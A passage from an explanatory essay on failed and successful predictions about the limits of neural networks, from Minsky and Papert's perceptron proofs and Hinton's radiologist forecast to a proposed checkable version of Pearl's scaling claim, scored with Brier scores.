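- both switches up, lamp off: a + b ≤ θ

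If a and b are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so a + b > θ. That contradicts the requirement for both switches. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

Minsky and Papert used the same arithmetic to prove that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch of a drawing cannot reliably detect whether the drawing is in one piece. They constructed a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but changes at both ends separate them again. Each change on its own has to push the perceptron's total over the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, the two changes together push the total higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing as one piece.

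Adding a layer of units between the evidence and the answer solves the lamp problem. One unit can detect whether at least one switch is up, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit can combine the two results. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert doubted that the extra layers were worth pursuing. As quoted on the site Quotewise, they describe "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and call confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

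O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's guess in *Perceptrons* "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is a little harsh, because they labeled it as a guess and asked others to check it. Many readers took it as more than a guess. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert complains that people read the book as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He admits that "some hostility" lay behind the research, but points out that more than half the book is about things perceptrons can do.

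Neural network research shrank in the 1970s. People often blame Minsky and Papert's book, but Minsky and Papert blamed the lack of a better training method. Researchers had one by the mid-1980s, and Papert describes a small network with a middle layer that learned the staircase rule in 2,232 training cycles. He wasn't sure whether to be impressed that it learned the rule at all or struck by how slowly it did so.

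The book also contains an early version of the argument about scaling. Minsky and Papert observed that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones, and that making them larger and running them longer usually didn't help much. This was a fair description of the machines of the 1960s. In an expanded edition in 1988, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would also fail to scale up. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, is the method used to train today's language models.

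The argument about perceptrons closely resembles Pearl's. In both cases, people took a correct proof about a restricted machine as a forecast about machines without the restriction. Even after Papert had worked on perceptrons for years, he and Minsky sometimes needed years more to find out whether a hunch about them was true. This taught him to respect the "extraordinary difficulty of being sure" what a computational system can't do. Modern networks are far more complicated than perceptrons, so hunches about them deserve even less trust.

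### Radiologists, and the thirty-year cycle

Enthusiasts for deep learning have also made wrong predictions. In a 2016 talk in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus opens his Nautilus essay with this talk, and wrote in 2022 that no radiologist had lost their job to deep learning.

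The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than at the time of Hinton's talk. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, but his advice depended on the timing. If hospitals had followed it, they would have had too few radiologists in the early 2020s.

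Hinton made the benchmark error in another setting when he treated reading scans, a task that networks were getting good at, as the whole of a radiologist's job. Marcus points out that the systems of 2022 relied almost entirely on images and made little use of the patient's written history. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and decide which scan to do.

Even the best critics often have mixed records. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and AI* in 1965, when leading researchers expected quick success. He predicted that ambiguity and context in language would give programs great trouble, and that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", though there was little reason to believe him at the time, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. But he pushed the argument too far, writing that "the boundary may be near"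 and that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine for intelligence. He later denied having said that AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues rightly score the original article instead.

Dreyfus also thought that AI tended to have early success followed by unexpected difficulty. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) dates rounds of philosophical criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018, with difficulties or stagnation after the successes. These dates are approximate, since the criticism listed under 1958 includes Dreyfus's article from 1965. Two earlier rounds are also weak evidence for a third. There was criticism in 2018, including Pearl's and Marcus's, but no stagnation followed.

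In his conversation with The Peterman Post, Pearl recalls that researchers in 1965 probably expected human-level machines in about 20 years. Overconfident optimists and overconfident skeptics alike seldom found out quickly that they were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues cite research that experts judge poorly when feedback is slow or absent. Feedback is unusually fast in the debate over language models, because a critic who names a question can try it on a new model every few months, so there is less excuse for staying wrong.

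### Questions for the next claim

Someone who reads that AI will never do something, or can't do it without a particular ingredient, could start with these questions.

1. What did the person actually write, and when? Headlines and summaries tend to lose words like "today" and "only".
2. Which systems is the claim about, trained on what, and with which tools? "AI", "deep learning" and "a network that has seen only hospital records" are very different subjects.
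3. If there is a proof, does it describe those systems? Look for the assumption about the data first.
4. If there are examples, how many are there, who chose them, and has anyone tried them on the newest models with the details changed?
5. How do people do on the same test, and how does a simple program do?
6. What result would change the author's mind, and by what date?
7. How confident is the author, as a number?

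Few people say how likely they think their prediction is. A number is useful even when it is a guess, because it distinguishes doubt from a claim that something is impossible. In the 2025 essay *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini argues for wide margins of error. Carlini wouldn't be surprised if language models passed human experts within five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better, but expects something in between.

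### Turning Pearl's 2026 claim into a forecast

New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) reproduces a widely shared version of Pearl's current view. In a social media post of February 18, an account called Big Brain AI says he argues that "no amount of scaling" will take language models to general intelligence. That wording is the account's, but Pearl used a similar phrase, "not crossable by scaling up", on the Making Sense podcast in January. Neither version includes a date or a test.

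Pearl holds other people's claims to a higher standard than his own. When The Peterman Post asked him about companies that expect general intelligence within a few years, he complained about claims that machines are conscious. He said that anyone who makes such a claim should define consciousness, give a test for it, and explain which obstacle the new system has overcome. This is also a good standard for claims about the limits of deep learning. The raw-data test that Pearl proposed in the same interview has most of what a forecast needs.

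A checkable forecast based on this could read: "By December 31, 2028, no language model will solve 90 out of 100 new simulated systems of the kind used in *ACED*." It would need some rules:

- The testers build the systems after the model's training has ended, keep them secret, and assign the names of the variables at random.
- The model has no Internet access. It gets 15 experiments on each system and can see its full record of them.
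- It may write and run its own code, but the testers don't install any causal inference software.
- Twenty of the systems have two independent causes.
- If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the forecast is void.

A model that solved 90 systems could fail at most 10, so it would have to solve at least half of those with two causes. No model in *ACED* came close to that, and GPT-6 Astra's best overall result was 56%, so the threshold is well above anything reported so far but not absurdly high. Pearl himself proposes combining a language model with causal methods, so without the rule about software, he and his critics could both claim success.

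The testers should also give the systems to trained scientists. If the scientists can't solve 90 either, a model's failure wouldn't reveal a limit peculiar to language models. A model that succeeded would have passed the test Pearl himself suggested, in about the only form anyone can run, but that wouldn't mean it had general intelligence.

Pearl hasn't attached a probability to his claim. Suppose a supporter who takes "not crossable" seriously gives a 95% chance that no model will pass. A Brier score can grade that forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

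| Stated chance that no model passes | Score if none passes | Score if one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The supporter gets an almost perfect score if no model passes, but one wrong prediction at 95% carries the same penalty as 361 correct ones. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster has to score lower than that to do better than guessing.

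The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster's real belief is q and the stated probability is p, the score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. Suppose the supporter privately thinks the chance is 70%. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 95%, to sound more convincing, gives 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27, which is worse than saying 50%.

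One forecast isn't enough to tell skill from luck. A critic who expects to keep commenting on AI could make several, such as whether any model will solve 60, 75 or 90 of the systems by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. Those nine forecasts would tend to succeed or fail together, so adding some on robots, medicine and other subjects would be better still.

### Why seven cases can't give a failure rate

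The seven cases in the table don't show that predictions of this type nearly always fail, because all seven are famous, and a prediction's fame depends partly on how it turned out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers publish 130 predictions about what neural networks won't be able to do, and 100 of them hold while 30 fail. A failed prediction is fun to quote, so it has a one in five chance of becoming famous. A correct one, such as a prediction that a network won't work at a different hospital, has a one in a hundred chance. We would then expect six famous failures and one famous success. The failure rate would be 86% among the famous predictions and 23% among all of them.

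The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since people may repeat a prominent critic's successful predictions and forget the failed ones. Nobody has counted, so we don't know which direction the bias is in.

The seven cases also aren't independent, so they provide much less evidence than seven separate trials would. Pearl figures in several of them, and the critics read and cited one another. More importantly, most of the verdicts depend on the same few years of progress in language models. If that progress had stalled in 2023, several of the predictions that failed would now look successful.

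The table also includes only skeptics' predictions. Hinton's advice about radiologists and half of Kurzweil's predictions failed too, so we can't use the table to judge whether skeptics or enthusiasts have the worse record.

Calculating a failure rate would require a list of predictions compiled without looking at the outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues used a similar list to study predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Two researchers had searched the online literature for predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts disagreed about as widely as non-experts did. For claims about limits, one could take every paper from a large 2019 machine learning conference, extract each statement about what some type of system can't do, and have several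 people score the statements without seeing the authors' names.
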